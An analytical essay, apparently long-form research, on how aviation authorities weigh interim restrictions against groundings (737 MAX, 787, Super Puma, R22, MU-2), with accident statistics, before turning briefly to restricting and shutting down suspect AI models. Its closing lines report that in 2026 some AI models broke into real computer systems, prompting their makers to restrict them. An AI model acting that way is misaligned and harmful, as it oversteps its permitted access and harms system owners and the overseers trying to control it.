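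Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, later told the committee's staff that the agency had relied on pilots because the cockpit's design did too, saying "Pilots are part of the system". In February 2019 he had told DeFazio that the Lion Air crash was a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 new MAXs between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387, so the number of flights exposed to the fault rose by more than half while the instructions stayed the same.

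### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Ethiopia's accident investigators reconstructed the flight from its recorders. The left angle-of-attack sensor failed just after take-off and set off the captain's stick shaker. The autopilot disconnected, the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS then lowered the nose for nine seconds.

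The captain trimmed briefly in the other direction, and MCAS activated again. The two pilots then worked together to reverse part of the movement. The co-pilot called for the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and they disconnected the motor about 35 seconds after the first activation. The next MCAS command had no effect, so the drill had worked as intended.

But the stabiliser was still well below the position it had held before MCAS moved it, and the switches had also disconnected the pilots' electric trim. The pilots now had only the hand wheel, and they could not turn it. The force needed to turn the wheel grows with airspeed and with how hard the pilots are pulling on the column. The engines had stayed at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed of 340 knots.

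After pulling for more than two minutes, the crew apparently reconnected the motor. They made two electric trim inputs, too brief to raise the nose much. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people aboard.

The pilots made two serious mistakes. They left the engines at high power, and they turned the motor back on although the November order told them to leave it off. But the order said only that they *could* trim before using the switches, when at that speed they needed to. A crew who moved the switches early and trimmed late might have followed the drill as written and still been unable to turn the trim wheel. The crew on the night before the Lion Air crash had avoided this, so recovery was possible, but it required pilots to do several things in a good order while the alarms continued.

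### How well did crews have to perform?

The House committee's delivery figures allow a rough estimate of how dangerous the MAX looked after one crash. About 240 were in service by late October 2018, 17 months after the first. If deliveries were steady and each aircraft flew 3,000 hours a year, the fleet had flown about 510,000 hours by then. One loss in that time is a rate of about 2 per million hours, almost exactly EASA's cut-off for grounding. That is twice the FAA's limit for considering urgent action, but well below the FAA's ceiling for passenger service.

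One crash is very little evidence. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.1 to 9 per million hours, and the estimate of fleet hours is also rough. At the best guess of 2 per million, a restriction would have had to make the aircraft about 23 times safer for it to fly for the seven months from December to July and stay within EASA's table.

The FAA's 99-in-100 assumption implied an even larger improvement. If 1% of sensor faults led to 3 crashes per 100 million hours, the faults occurred about 3 times per million hours, and with the instructions, crews would survive nearly all of them. The table shows what would happen if more crews failed. Its figures are illustrative and assume that an average of 400 aircraft fly a total of 700,000 hours until July.

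| Crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Expected crashes by July 2019 | Expected deaths by July 2019 | Flying time EASA's table would allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.02 | 4 | 5,000 hours |
| 1 in 20 | 77 | 0.1 | 20 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 0.2 | 40 | 500 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 1 | 200 | 100 hours |

Each aircraft would have flown about 1,750 hours by July. EASA's table would have permitted that many hours only if at least 97% of crews succeeded. The FAA's guideline of three deaths during a repair program would have required slightly more than 99%. The FAA's assumption about pilots therefore brought the risk close to its guideline and left no margin if they did worse.

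And there was little reason to expect 99%. Of the two crews known to have met the fault, one had controlled it and the other had not, although neither had seen the November instructions. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no record that Boeing had told the FAA about this. In September 2019, the NTSB pointed out that Boeing had expected pilots to respond within four seconds but had not allowed for the alarms that a bad sensor would set off at the same time.

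The FAA could have checked its figure without the test pilot's result by putting a few dozen ordinary airline crews in a simulator, giving them the new manual page and failing the sensor without warning. Even 30 crews would probably have shown whether the crews' failure rate was closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 5. The test would have taken weeks, during which the agency could have grounded the aircraft or paused new deliveries.

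If 99 of 100 crews would have coped, the chance of another crash between the November order and 10 March was about 1%. The crash could have been extraordinary bad luck, but it is much more likely that the assumption about crews was wrong.

### The defence and the official reviews

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after most other authorities had acted. Bahrami said that data from the two flights and a part found in the wreckage had convinced him that the flights were alike. On 12 March, the agency had completed another TARAM analysis, which it said supported the grounding.

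Dickson defended the earlier decision at the December 2019 hearing. Referring to the emergency AD, he said that "immediate aggressive action was being taken" (Aerospace America, 2019). He agreed that the December 2018 analysis showed an unacceptable risk but argued that the FAA had already begun to deal with it. He also told the committee that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash at the time. That is hard to reconcile with his later written answer that the agency knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to lower the nose.

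The House committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had gambled with public safety by trusting the bulletin and the AD to protect passengers until the repair. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan". Two senior Republicans had argued in Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020) that the FAA had followed its certification process, using assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. Both sides, however, accept that the assumptions failed.

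In a narrower review of the decision, the Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2023 that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its usual process for assessing risk, HSToday reported. The review also found weaknesses in that process, including guidance unchanged for more than a decade and a lack of measurable data on how people perform. According to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, it found that FAA leaders had waited for better data after the second crash and had not overruled staff who wanted a grounding.

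This finding clears officials of breaking the rules, but it reflects worse on the method, because analysts could follow every step and still produce a calculation that relied heavily on a guess about pilots. They also had incomplete information about the system. An earlier inspector general audit found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash, as AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues* reported. Boeing briefed the agency on MCAS's development on 17 December, two weeks after the risk estimate. Its slides showed that engineers had judged repeated activations no worse than a single one. The FAA began its first detailed review of the system only in January 2019 and had not finished it when the second aircraft crashed.

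The accident investigators disagree about how much the pilots contributed. Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed causes including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about crews, the missing information on MCAS, a badly calibrated replacement sensor and the way the pilots shared the work. In its final report, published in December 2022, Ethiopia blamed MCAS for making Flight 302 unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause but held that a crew who managed the emergency properly, using the procedures of the time, could have recovered. French investigators also thought Ethiopia had given too little attention to the crew's actions.

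Even if the NTSB is right, that does not justify keeping the MAX flying. It was not enough that a good crew could save the aircraft, because the FAA had assumed that 99 of 100 crews would, including tired and inexperienced ones who had never seen the failure before.

The FAA replaced the emergency order in November 2020, sixteen months after it had first expected the repair. The new order requires software that compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS can now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and never too strongly for a pilot to counter with the control column. The FAA also revised the crew procedures and made pilots practise them in a simulator before flying the MAX again.

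## What does a restriction cost compared with a grounding, and do authorities diverge?

The FAA put the cost of its November 2018 instructions to MAX pilots at $3,825. The grounding that followed cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to Shepardson's *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash* (2023). The figures are not comparable, because the FAA counted only the work of changing a flight manual. Still, a restriction is usually much cheaper than a grounding, and the difference may affect how soon an authority acts.

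### The $1,190 restriction

In April 2018, the FAA limited how far some 787s could fly from an airport. It estimated the cost at $1,190, assuming an hour's work at $85 for each of 14 US aircraft. The estimate left out the extra fuel for longer routes and the passengers or cargo that airlines might leave behind to meet the new weight limits. It also left out about 250 affected aircraft registered in other countries.

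Rolls-Royce, which makes the engine, reported far larger sums. Its *2019 Full Year Results* (2020) put cash spending on Trent 1000 problems at £578 million for 2019 and £2.4 billion for 2017 to 2023. The company also took a £1.36 billion charge against its 2019 profits, after a £790 million charge in 2018. Le Journal de l'Aviation, a French trade publication, reported that the 2019 charge covered disruption to airlines, workshop visits and possible losses on future contracts. According to AirInsight, about 30 Boeing 787s were still parked for repairs in early 2020.

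Rolls-Royce would have had to spend most of this money even without the distance limit, because the engines needed new parts and the totals include faults unrelated to the limit. The limit therefore cost far more than $1,190 and far less than £2.4 billion, but the accounts don't allow a closer estimate.

The cost of a grounding would have come on top of the repair bill. If the FAA's count of 262 aircraft was right, airlines would have lost about 140,000 aircraft-days (one aircraft out of service for one day) by parking them all for the 18 months that the 140-minute limit lasted.

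### Four groundings

| Grounding | Aircraft | Duration | Aircraft-days lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Airlines MD-80s, 2008 | About 300 | Up to 4 days | Up to 1,200 |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | About 50 | About 100 days | 5,000 |
| DC-10, 1979 | 274 | 37 days | 10,000 |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 | 387 | 616 days in the US | 240,000 |

The 787 grounding followed two incidents in which a battery overheated. The grounding was long, but few airlines had the aircraft yet. Airlines lost over 20 times as many aircraft-days to the MAX grounding as to either the 787 or the DC-10 grounding, though the last eight months of the MAX grounding fell in the pandemic, when airlines had little use for the aircraft.

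Even a short grounding can disrupt many people if the fleet is busy. *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson and McCabe, 2008) reports that American Airlines cancelled 3,100 flights over four days in April 2008, affecting more than 250,000 passengers. The FAA had found no new defect, but the aircraft did not comply with an existing airworthiness directive. Critics called the grounding an overreaction, only days after a congressional hearing into whether the agency had been too lenient with Southwest. Stimpson and McCabe were part of a team that reviewed the FAA's conduct for the government. The team wanted inspectors to keep the power to ground a non-compliant aircraft without first proving it dangerous. It also suggested that the FAA check an airline's progress before the compliance deadline if the airline asked, to make sudden cancellations less likely.

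TravelPulse's *Cost Of Boeing 737 Max Grounding Exceeds $4 Billion* reported an estimate that airlines had by then lost 41 million seats and $4.1 billion in potential revenue. China Southern had lost the most ($370 million), followed by Air Canada ($300 million) and Southwest ($290 million). Lost revenue overstates the damage, because an airline saves fuel when it cancels a flight and can move some passengers to other flights. According to WJCT's *Boeing 737 Max Grounding Takes Toll On Airlines And Passengers*, Southwest said the grounding reduced its second-quarter 2019 profit by $175 million, and flydubai cancelled 17% of its schedule.

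Manufacturers' losses are harder to attribute to a grounding. Boeing's direct costs included fines and legal fees, which it would have owed for the crashes and its own conduct even if the MAX had kept flying. After the DC-10 returned to service, deliveries fell from 41 in 1980 to 25 in 1981 and 11 in 1982, according to the trade publication The Air Current. The manufacturer's president blamed some of the lost sales on the Chicago crash "and its aftermath", but two more DC-10s had crashed by the end of 1979. Boeing's shares fell 6.2% on 12 March 2019, before the US grounded the MAX and while the FAA was still defending it.

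### What passengers paid and whether they stayed away

Divakaruni and Navarro (2025), in *Capacity Disruptions and Pricing*, compared US fares before and after the MAX grounding on routes where an airline had relied heavily on the aircraft and routes where it had not. Southwest's fares rose by 1.7%, or about $4, on the routes where it had flown the MAX.

Fuel explains only about a fifth of Southwest's fare increase. Replacing a MAX flight with an older 737 cost the airline about $8 more per passenger, but the MAX had made only about a tenth of the flights on those routes, so the average extra cost was about 80 cents. Southwest had few spare aircraft, so seats became scarce and it could charge more. United and American had more spare aircraft, and their fares rose roughly in line with their costs.

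Ticket sales suggest that passengers did not avoid the DC-10 or the 737 MAX for long. Barnett and Lofaso (1983), in *After the Crash*, examined airlines' market shares and found no detectable resistance to the DC-10 less than a year after the Chicago crash. An MIT thesis, *A statistical analysis of the potential impact of Boeing 737 MAX crashes*, found no statistically significant avoidance of the MAX on one American Airlines route and one Air Canada route, though two routes are a small sample. In 1980, however, 5% of people told pollsters that they would not fly on a DC-10. Some reluctant passengers may not have known which aircraft they had booked.

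It is unclear how many travellers drove instead of flying when the MAX was grounded, which matters because driving is much more dangerous than flying. In INFORMS's *The Boeing 737 MAX Crisis* (2019), the statistician Arnold Barnett estimated the risk of death on a MAX flight at about 1 in 300,000, compared with 1 in 7.9 million for air travel generally. US roads had about 1.1 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2019, so a 300-mile drive was about as dangerous as a flight on a MAX.

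Suppose the higher fares deterred 1.7% of Southwest's passengers on the affected routes, and all of them drove 300 miles instead. Of every 1,000 passengers, about 100 would have avoided a MAX and 17 would have driven. The driving would have added about a sixth of the danger that the grounding removed, so the grounding would still have saved lives. If the defect had been less than a sixth as dangerous, the grounding would have killed more people than it saved. These assumptions are pessimistic, since many people would have stayed at home or used another airline, but they show why grounding a type for a minor defect can be a mistake.

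### Does a low cost bring action forward or put off a grounding?

There is some evidence that authorities act earlier when the measure costs airlines little. The FAA restricted the 787 based on an engineering analysis, before any of the aircraft had lost both engines to the fault. It would probably have wanted more evidence before grounding 262 airliners. Transport Canada limited the A220's thrust while the cause was still unknown and nobody had been hurt.

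Authorities can also ground a type quickly. After a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 on 5 January 2024, the FAA grounded the aircraft with that type of panel the next day. It grounded the MD-11 four days after the Louisville crash. But in both cases a large part had already come off an aircraft in public view. A restriction that costs operators little is most useful before such a failure, when the evidence is weaker.

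The MAX is the best evidence for the opposite effect, in which a restriction delays a grounding. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA relied on its instructions to pilots to keep the type in service. Without that option, officials would have had to choose between grounding the MAX and openly doing nothing. They might still have let it fly, so the case doesn't prove that the instructions delayed a grounding, but the instructions made the decision to keep it flying much easier to defend.

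Two other findings point to delay, though in neither case did a restriction clearly replace a grounding. The Senate Commerce Committee staff found that the FAA had let Southwest fly dozens of aircraft for several years without knowing whether they were airworthy. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports the Transportation Department inspector general's warning that pilots were still vulnerable to a MAX engine problem, seen in 2023, that can put smoke in the cockpit. A permanent fix was pending, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft that would need it.

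A restriction may also be less likely to become a substitute for repair if it inconveniences the people who profit from the aircraft. The 787's limits made some routes longer or impossible, so airlines had a reason to press Rolls-Royce for new blades. The MAX instructions cost airlines almost nothing, and airlines could keep taking new aircraft as if the problem had been solved.

### The order in which countries stopped the MAX

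The Ethiopian Airlines crash happened on Sunday 10 March 2019. By Wednesday evening the MAX had no major market left.

| Date | Who acted | Reason given, where known |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China, Indonesia and Ethiopia | China pointed to similarities between the two crashes |
| 12 March | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU | EASA cited an abundance of caution and passenger safety |
| 13 March | New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Hong Kong and others | New Zealand had consulted other authorities, including the FAA |
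| 13 March | Canada, then the United States | Both cited new evidence |

Aviation Today (2019) dated EASA's order to Wednesday, but *Boeing 737 Max Is Grounded Across the World* (Palazzo and Whitley, 2019) listed the European ban as having already happened by early that morning. The bans also differed in scope. Fortune (2019) reported that China and Indonesia at first stopped only their own airlines from flying the MAX, while Singapore barred all operators from flying it.

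Some countries could ground the MAX at little cost. No Australian airline was flying it, according to Associated Press' *Which countries have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX jets* (2019), and only Fiji Airways flew it to New Zealand. Canada and the United States had large airlines that depended on it, and they acted last. But cost does not explain China's timing. China moved first, although China Southern later lost more revenue than any other airline in the estimate.

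Rivalry may partly explain why China acted without waiting for Washington, though the safety case was strong enough on its own. Chad Ohlandt, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Palazzo and Whitley that China wanted its regulator to be considered a "gold standard" like the FAA. The United States and Ethiopia also disagreed over who should read the flight recorders. Ethiopia wanted British investigators, and US officials pressed for their own.

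On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, defended the MAX, and the agency said no other authority had given it data that would justify action. Canada's transport minister, Marc Garneau, also thought it was too early to know the cause. The same day, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called President Trump to vouch for the aircraft. There is no sign that the call changed the FAA's position, and Trump announced the US grounding the next day.

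The inspector general's 2023 report found that individual FAA engineers had recommended a grounding because the two crashes looked alike, but officials in Washington and Seattle decided against it. Shepardson's account is less favourable to the FAA than AVweb's, which reported that leaders had not overruled staff who wanted a grounding.

In a draft analysis dated 12 March, an engineer estimated the risk at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. One official took this to mean a 25% chance of another crash within 60 days. If 387 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, that chance would equal about 1.5 crashes per million flight hours, and EASA's table would allow only 12 days of flying at that rate. The FAA later cited an analysis dated 12 March in support of the grounding. According to the inspector general, the engineer's draft was unfinished and managers had not reviewed it, because detailed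 flight data were missing.

Barnett criticised the FAA for insisting on evidence that linked the crashes. He argued that nobody would ask for more data if two aircraft of a new type crashed on their first day in service, and that the MAX's record was closer to that than to a long, safe one. He added that two unrelated faults would have been worse than one. This is only partly right, because the second crash might have had nothing to do with the design. The FAA's mistake was to treat that possibility as a reason to let the MAX keep flying, when it could have grounded the aircraft for a few days and found out.

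The inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as a grounding, according to HSToday, and the agency agreed.

### Airlines that stopped first

An airline can park its own aircraft without proving that an unsafe condition exists. Japan's two largest airlines, which flew nearly half of the world's 787s, stopped flying them in January 2013, shortly before the FAA's order. In October 2019, Swiss briefly grounded its A220s for engine checks after a third engine failure. It resumed flights before Transport Canada limited the aircraft's thrust.

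Airlines sometimes ground their own aircraft for reasons other than safety. The Russian airline S7 parked its two MAXs in March 2019 until it knew more about the crash, and said its schedule would not suffer. But Sunwing, a Canadian airline, parked four for "commercial reasons unrelated to safety", including bans at some of its destinations. Each ban made the MAX less useful to airlines elsewhere, so countries that had not yet acted had less to lose by grounding it. American's 2008 grounding was voluntary only in a narrow sense, since the airline expected the FAA to take action against it.

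### The Super Puma

Authorities can disagree for much longer than they did over the MAX. On 29 April 2016 an EC225 Super Puma helicopter crashed near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people aboard. A gear in the main gearbox had broken up, and the rotor came off in flight. Britain and Norway, where Super Pumas carried workers to offshore oil platforms, barred commercial flights. EASA, which oversaw the design, ordered inspections on 3 May and did not prohibit flight until 2 June.

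On 7 October EASA let the EC225 and the related AS332 L2 fly again. The type of gear involved in the accident had to be replaced with one that had a better record. EASA (2016) cut the replacement's permitted life by more than half and required frequent checks for metal particles from the gearbox. But FlightGlobal reported that EASA admitted the manufacturer still did not fully understand the root cause. Britain and Norway kept their bans and said they would wait for more information from the accident investigation.

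Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) set out its conditions in February 2017. According to the CAA's *Minutes of the 505th Board Meeting* (2017), these included stricter equipment checks, more frequent monitoring and a permanent ban on certain gears, including any that had had a shock load. The CAA also had to approve a safety case, a documented argument that the helicopter was safe to operate.

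EASA's later orders suggest that the extra caution was reasonable. According to a list in CAA (2017), EASA replaced its October order in March 2017 with an emergency AD that added the gearbox's oil cooler to the inspections. In June it added a modification. Britain and Norway announced in July that they would lift their bans, although the investigation was unfinished. The CAA relied on what it called the "best known root cause" and on evidence about the life of the gears and the detection of metal particles. EASA, Britain and Norway all eventually accepted an incomplete explanation, but Britain and Norway wanted more protection first.

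Airbus Helicopters, the manufacturer, wanted the type back in service, and its chief executive said in October 2016 that everyone involved could eventually be convinced. The BBC's *Super Puma 225s can take to the skies again* (2017) reported that the union Unite expressed concern when the bans ended. The CAA's board minutes for February and March 2017 record discussion of safety conditions but not of the manufacturer's losses. But some of the evidence came from Airbus in confidence, so outsiders could not check it.

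The regulators had also agreed to separate the safety decision from the commercial one. They would first decide whether the helicopters were safe enough, and the industry would then find out whether crews and passengers were willing to fly in them (CAA, *Minutes of the 506th Board Meeting*, 2017).

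## Is there statistical evidence that restrictions prevent accidents?

EASA, Britain and Norway relied on new limits and checks to prevent another Super Puma crash, but large aircraft crash so rarely that a few years without a crash can't show whether such measures worked. Small aircraft crash more often, and two small types had enough accidents to compare the years before and after the FAA restricted them. Accidents fell steeply for both types. But the FAA changed pilot training at the same time, so the figures do not show how much the operating limits achieved on their own.

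### Rotor strikes on the Robinson R22

The R22 is a two-seat helicopter popular with flying schools because it is small and cheap to run, and the R44 is a four-seat version. On some flights, the main rotor blades swung far out of their normal path and hit the tail or cabin, and the helicopter broke up. NTSB's *Robinson Helicopter Company R22 Loss of Main Rotor Control Accidents* (1996) counted 31 such accidents involving R22s worldwide since 1981, and three involving R44s. Investigators found no mechanical fault that could have started any of them.

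In one of these accidents, near Richmond, California, in 1992, a student was taping her lesson. The instructor, who had about 2,000 hours in the R22, was talking in level cruise when the helicopter broke up. The recording showed that the rotor was turning at normal speed. The NTSB concluded that many of the accidents most likely began with a large, abrupt movement of the controls, because the R22 responds very quickly to them. The blades could then hit the body in under half a second, too fast for an instructor to intervene unless he was already holding the control.

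The NTSB also compared fatal accidents in which US pilots lost control without a known mechanical cause or an encounter with bad weather.

| Helicopter | Fatal loss-of-control accidents, 1981–94 | Flight hours | Rate per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson R22 | 23 | 1,524,483 | 1.51 |
| Bell 47 | 6 | 2,343,215 | 0.26 |
| Hughes 269 | 5 | 1,992,301 | 0.25 |
| Bell 206 | 2 | 13,369,702 | 0.015 |

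The flight hours came from a survey, so the NTSB recalculated the rates using the highest and lowest plausible hours. The R22's lowest rate (0.96) was still above the highest for the Bell 47 (0.73), which flying schools also used heavily.

According to FlightGlobal, the NTSB recommended grounding both Robinson models, and the FAA refused. In January 1995 the FAA instead barred them from flying in surface winds above 25 knots, gusts above 15 knots, or moderate or worse turbulence. In February it added SFAR 73, a special federal aviation regulation requiring extra instruction and regular flight reviews in the type. The FAA eased the wind and turbulence limits for experienced pilots a year after imposing them.

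### Why one clean year was not enough

In April 1996 the NTSB prematurely suggested that the changes had been effective, noting that no US R22 had suffered a rotor strike in the year or so since they were made. US R22s had suffered 21 rotor strikes in the previous 14 years, or 1.5 a year, so there was about a one in five chance of a year without one even if nothing had changed. The NTSB's list of accidents includes no US rotor strikes between November 1987 and November 1990, before any of these restrictions existed.

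Later figures are much stronger evidence. FAA's *Robinson R-22/R-44 Special Training and Experience Requirements* (2009) covers nearly 100 R22 accidents between 2005 and 2008. None involved any of the hazards that SFAR 73 training addresses: low rotor speed, near-weightless flight (low G), and the rotor hub hitting its mast. US R22s flew about 331,000 hours in 2007. At that pace they would have flown about 1.3 million hours over the four years, and the old rate would have produced about 18 rotor strikes. Luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference, provided that the FAA reviewed all the accidents and classified them correctly.

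It is harder to tell which measure worked. Besides the wind limits and the training, the R22 gained a more powerful engine and a governor that automatically holds the rotor speed steady. The FAA also emphasized these hazards more in its pilot handbook and tests. The FAA thought SFAR 73 had contributed significantly but accepted that it might not be the only cause. The wind limits probably contributed little, since the NTSB knew of winds or gusts above 15 knots in only eight of the 31 accidents.

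One part of the training may have been harmful. SFAR 73 required pilots to receive low-G training in flight, although ADs from 1995 prohibited anyone from deliberately inducing low G in these helicopters because it was dangerous. The FAA did not remove the contradictory requirement until 2024. We cannot tell from the accident totals whether those lessons prevented or caused deaths, because every pilot was subject to all of the rules.

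If the package did work, the FAA could have acted much sooner. In a review completed in October 1982, the FAA called the training rules for small helicopters inadequate and proposed a team to recommend changes. The NTSB found no sign that the FAA ever formed the team. US R22s had 17 more rotor strikes before the 1995 measures.

The R22 also did not become an unusually safe helicopter. In 2007, R22s and R44s together had 10.5 accidents of all kinds per 100,000 hours, compared with 11.7 for two other training types, but the FAA acknowledged that the R22's rate alone would have been higher than theirs. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that after a fatal R22 crash in January 2012, British investigators were still asking for design rules that would make loss of main rotor control less likely.

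### The Mitsubishi MU-2

The MU-2 is a fast business aircraft with two turboprop engines. It rolls by raising spoilers, which are panels on the wing, instead of using ailerons. By 2005 most corporate owners had sold theirs, and the aircraft had passed to cargo companies and private pilots, who generally had less experience with high-performance aircraft.

Flying magazine described an FAA letter from that September that counted 11 accidents and 12 deaths in 18 months. Flying's *Dangerous Airplanes or Dangerous Pilots?* reports that Tom Tancredo, a Colorado congressman, introduced legislation to ground the type. The FAA reviewed the aircraft for the third time and again found that it met its original certification standards. But the FAA's *MU-2B Series Airplane Safety Evaluation Report* (2005) put the MU-2B's fatal accident rate at about 2.5 times that of similar aircraft, and its rate of fatal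 loss of control during emergencies at seven times theirs. These rates are per registered aircraft because the FAA had no figures for hours flown.

The FAA left the MU-2 in service and restricted who could fly it and how. It had found 23 approved training programmes with little in common, many of which taught techniques that contradicted the flight manual. *Special Federal Aviation Regulation No. 108* (2008) replaced them with one programme and a yearly proficiency test. Pilots in command also needed 100 hours in multi-engine aircraft and had to use a standard checklist. A pilot flying alone at night or on instruments generally needed a working autopilot. The rules became compulsory in February 2009.

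AIN's *MU-2 SFAR could serve as guide for safety gurus* (2009) was already holding the rule up as a model that October, when the type had had one accident since the final rule, and nobody had died in it. The rule had been compulsory for only eight months. At the old average of two fatal accidents a year, there was about a one in four chance of eight months without one. AIN (2016) later made a more useful comparison of the eight years on either side of April 2008:

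| | Eight years before | Eight years after |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents | 16 | 3 |
| Deaths | 35 | 12 |

If the rule had made no difference and pilots had flown as much as before, each of the 19 fatal accidents would have been equally likely to happen in either period. The chance of three or fewer in the second would then be about 1 in 450. The number of deaths is a less reliable guide, since seven of the 12 occurred in a single crash in March 2016.

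The FAA's own figures differ. In its 2016 revision of the rule, published in the Federal Register, the FAA reported 80 accidents "with 40 fatalities" in the 20 years before the rule, and two fatal accidents since. AIN counted 35 deaths in eight of those 20 years, so the FAA probably meant 40 fatal accidents, which would match its long-term average of two a year. Both sets of figures show a large fall after the rule.

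### Bad luck, less flying or a better rule?

Authorities tend to act after a run of accidents, which is usually partly bad luck. The next few years are therefore likely to look better even if the authority does nothing, which statisticians call regression to the mean. The MU-2 had four fatal accidents in 2004 and three in 2005. With an average of two a year, seven or more in two years would happen by chance about one time in nine. A return to two a year after 2005 would therefore not have shown whether the new rule worked.

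But fatal accidents fell from an average of exactly two a year in AIN's earlier period to about 0.4 a year in the later one. Because the earlier average was two, the bad run does not inflate the comparison, and regression to the mean can't explain the drop.

Reduced flying is harder to rule out as an explanation, because nobody seems to have published the MU-2's flight hours. The US fleet shrank from 397 aircraft in 2005 to about 300 in 2016, which accounts for only a small part of the improvement, but the remaining aircraft may also have flown less. If total flying had halved, the chance of three or fewer fatal accidents in the second period would rise from 1 in 450 to about 1 in 13. The FAA's 2005 evaluation contains a clear example of how reduced use can look like improved safety. The accident rate among corporate operators had fallen to zero in 1997, but by then most of them had stopped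 using the aircraft.

SFAR 108 probably prevented accidents, even though its training exercises were flawed. The FAA had written the exercises into the regulation itself, and several of the airspeeds were wrong. From 2012 the exercises also conflicted with the FAA's newer advice on stall recovery, because they told pilots to lose as little height as possible, which can lead to a second stall. The NTSB asked for a correction in 2014 after investigating a crash in Oklahoma. The FAA made it in 2016, moving the details into guidance that it could update more easily. Fatal accidents had fallen despite these errors, so regular practice to a common standard may have mattered more than the exact exercises.

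### How little a clean record proves

The R22 and MU-2 comparisons are possible only because both types had so many accidents. An airliner type usually has none while under restriction, so we can only estimate an upper limit for its accident rate.

If accidents happen independently at a rate of r per flight hour, the chance of having none in N hours is

**e^(−rN)**

This falls to 5% when rN is about 3, because e^(−3) is 0.05. The 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore

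**r = 3/N**

If the true rate were any higher, there would have been at least a 95% chance of an accident by now. The table shows how many accident-free hours an authority would need to rule out three different rates, assuming each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year.

| To show that the rate is below | Accident-free hours needed | Fleet of 100 | Fleet of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million (EASA's cut-off for grounding) | 1.5 million | 5 years | 6 months |
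| 1 in a million | 3 million | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million (EASA's target) | 30 million | 100 years | 10 years |

Few restrictions on airliners last long enough to show statistically whether they prevent accidents. The 787s under the 140-minute limit probably flew about 1.1 million hours while it applied, with no double engine failure. That puts the upper bound at 2.6 double failures per million hours, still above EASA's cut-off. The Electras flew perhaps 240,000 hours under their final speed limit in 1960. No wings failed in that time, but the rate could still have been as high as 13 wing failures per million hours, three times the estimated rate before the limit.

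The 737 MAX shows how misleading a clean record can be. Before the Lion Air crash, the type had flown roughly 510,000 hours without a fatal accident. That record was consistent with a fatal accident rate as high as 6 per million hours.

For the R22, which had no rotor strikes in 1.3 million hours, the same formula gives an upper bound of 2.3 per million hours, about a sixth of the old rate of 14. So the risk of a rotor strike probably fell at least sixfold.

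Accident-free hours are evidence of safety only in the conditions in which the aircraft flew. If an authority lifts a speed limit after a million safe hours, it has no such record for higher speeds, so it needs another reason to think the aircraft is safe there, such as a repair or a test.

### No general study of airworthiness directives

No published study appears to systematically measure whether ADs prevent accidents, or whether restrictions prevent them as well as groundings do. Neither the FAA's 2008 compliance audit nor the National Academies' review of TARAM compared accident rates with and without ADs. When the FAA made SFAR 73 open-ended in 2009, it estimated that the rule would save 22 lives over ten years, at a cost of $9.8 million. But in making that estimate, the FAA assumed that the old accidents would return without the rule.

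No authority could run the experiment that would give the clearest answer, because it would have to leave half of a suspect fleet unrestricted for comparison. Pooling many cases would be more practical, since the FAA's engineers already use TARAM to predict failures and deaths for many airliner defects. One defect seldom produces enough events to test a prediction, but several hundred defects together might. If failures were much more common than predicted, the FAA would know that its engineers were overrating the interim measures or underestimating the defects.

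## What carries over from aircraft to a suspect AI system, and what does not?

The FAA had more than a decade of accident records when it restricted the R22 and the MU-2. An AI company may replace a model within months, so anyone deciding whether to restrict it has much less evidence. Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, used aviation as a guide to AI safety standards but noted that developers revise AI systems faster than aircraft. Machine-learning models are also harder to interpret than ordinary software. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, highlighted Hunt's cautious approach of applying AI safety standards first where safety is less critical.

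In *Deployment corrections* (2023), O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed a range of responses to dangers that appear after a company has released a model, including emergency shutdown, and a process from preparation to recovery. A later paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), summarises the range as limits on users, frequency of access, features and uses, with shutdown at the far end. It also calls for continuous logging and thresholds for imposing such limits. An aviation authority's options form a similar scale, from a bulletin to a suspended certificate. Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, has since asked what AI companies could learn from the airlines.

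In 2026 companies began restricting their own models after some of them had broken into real computer systems.

### The incidents at Anthropic

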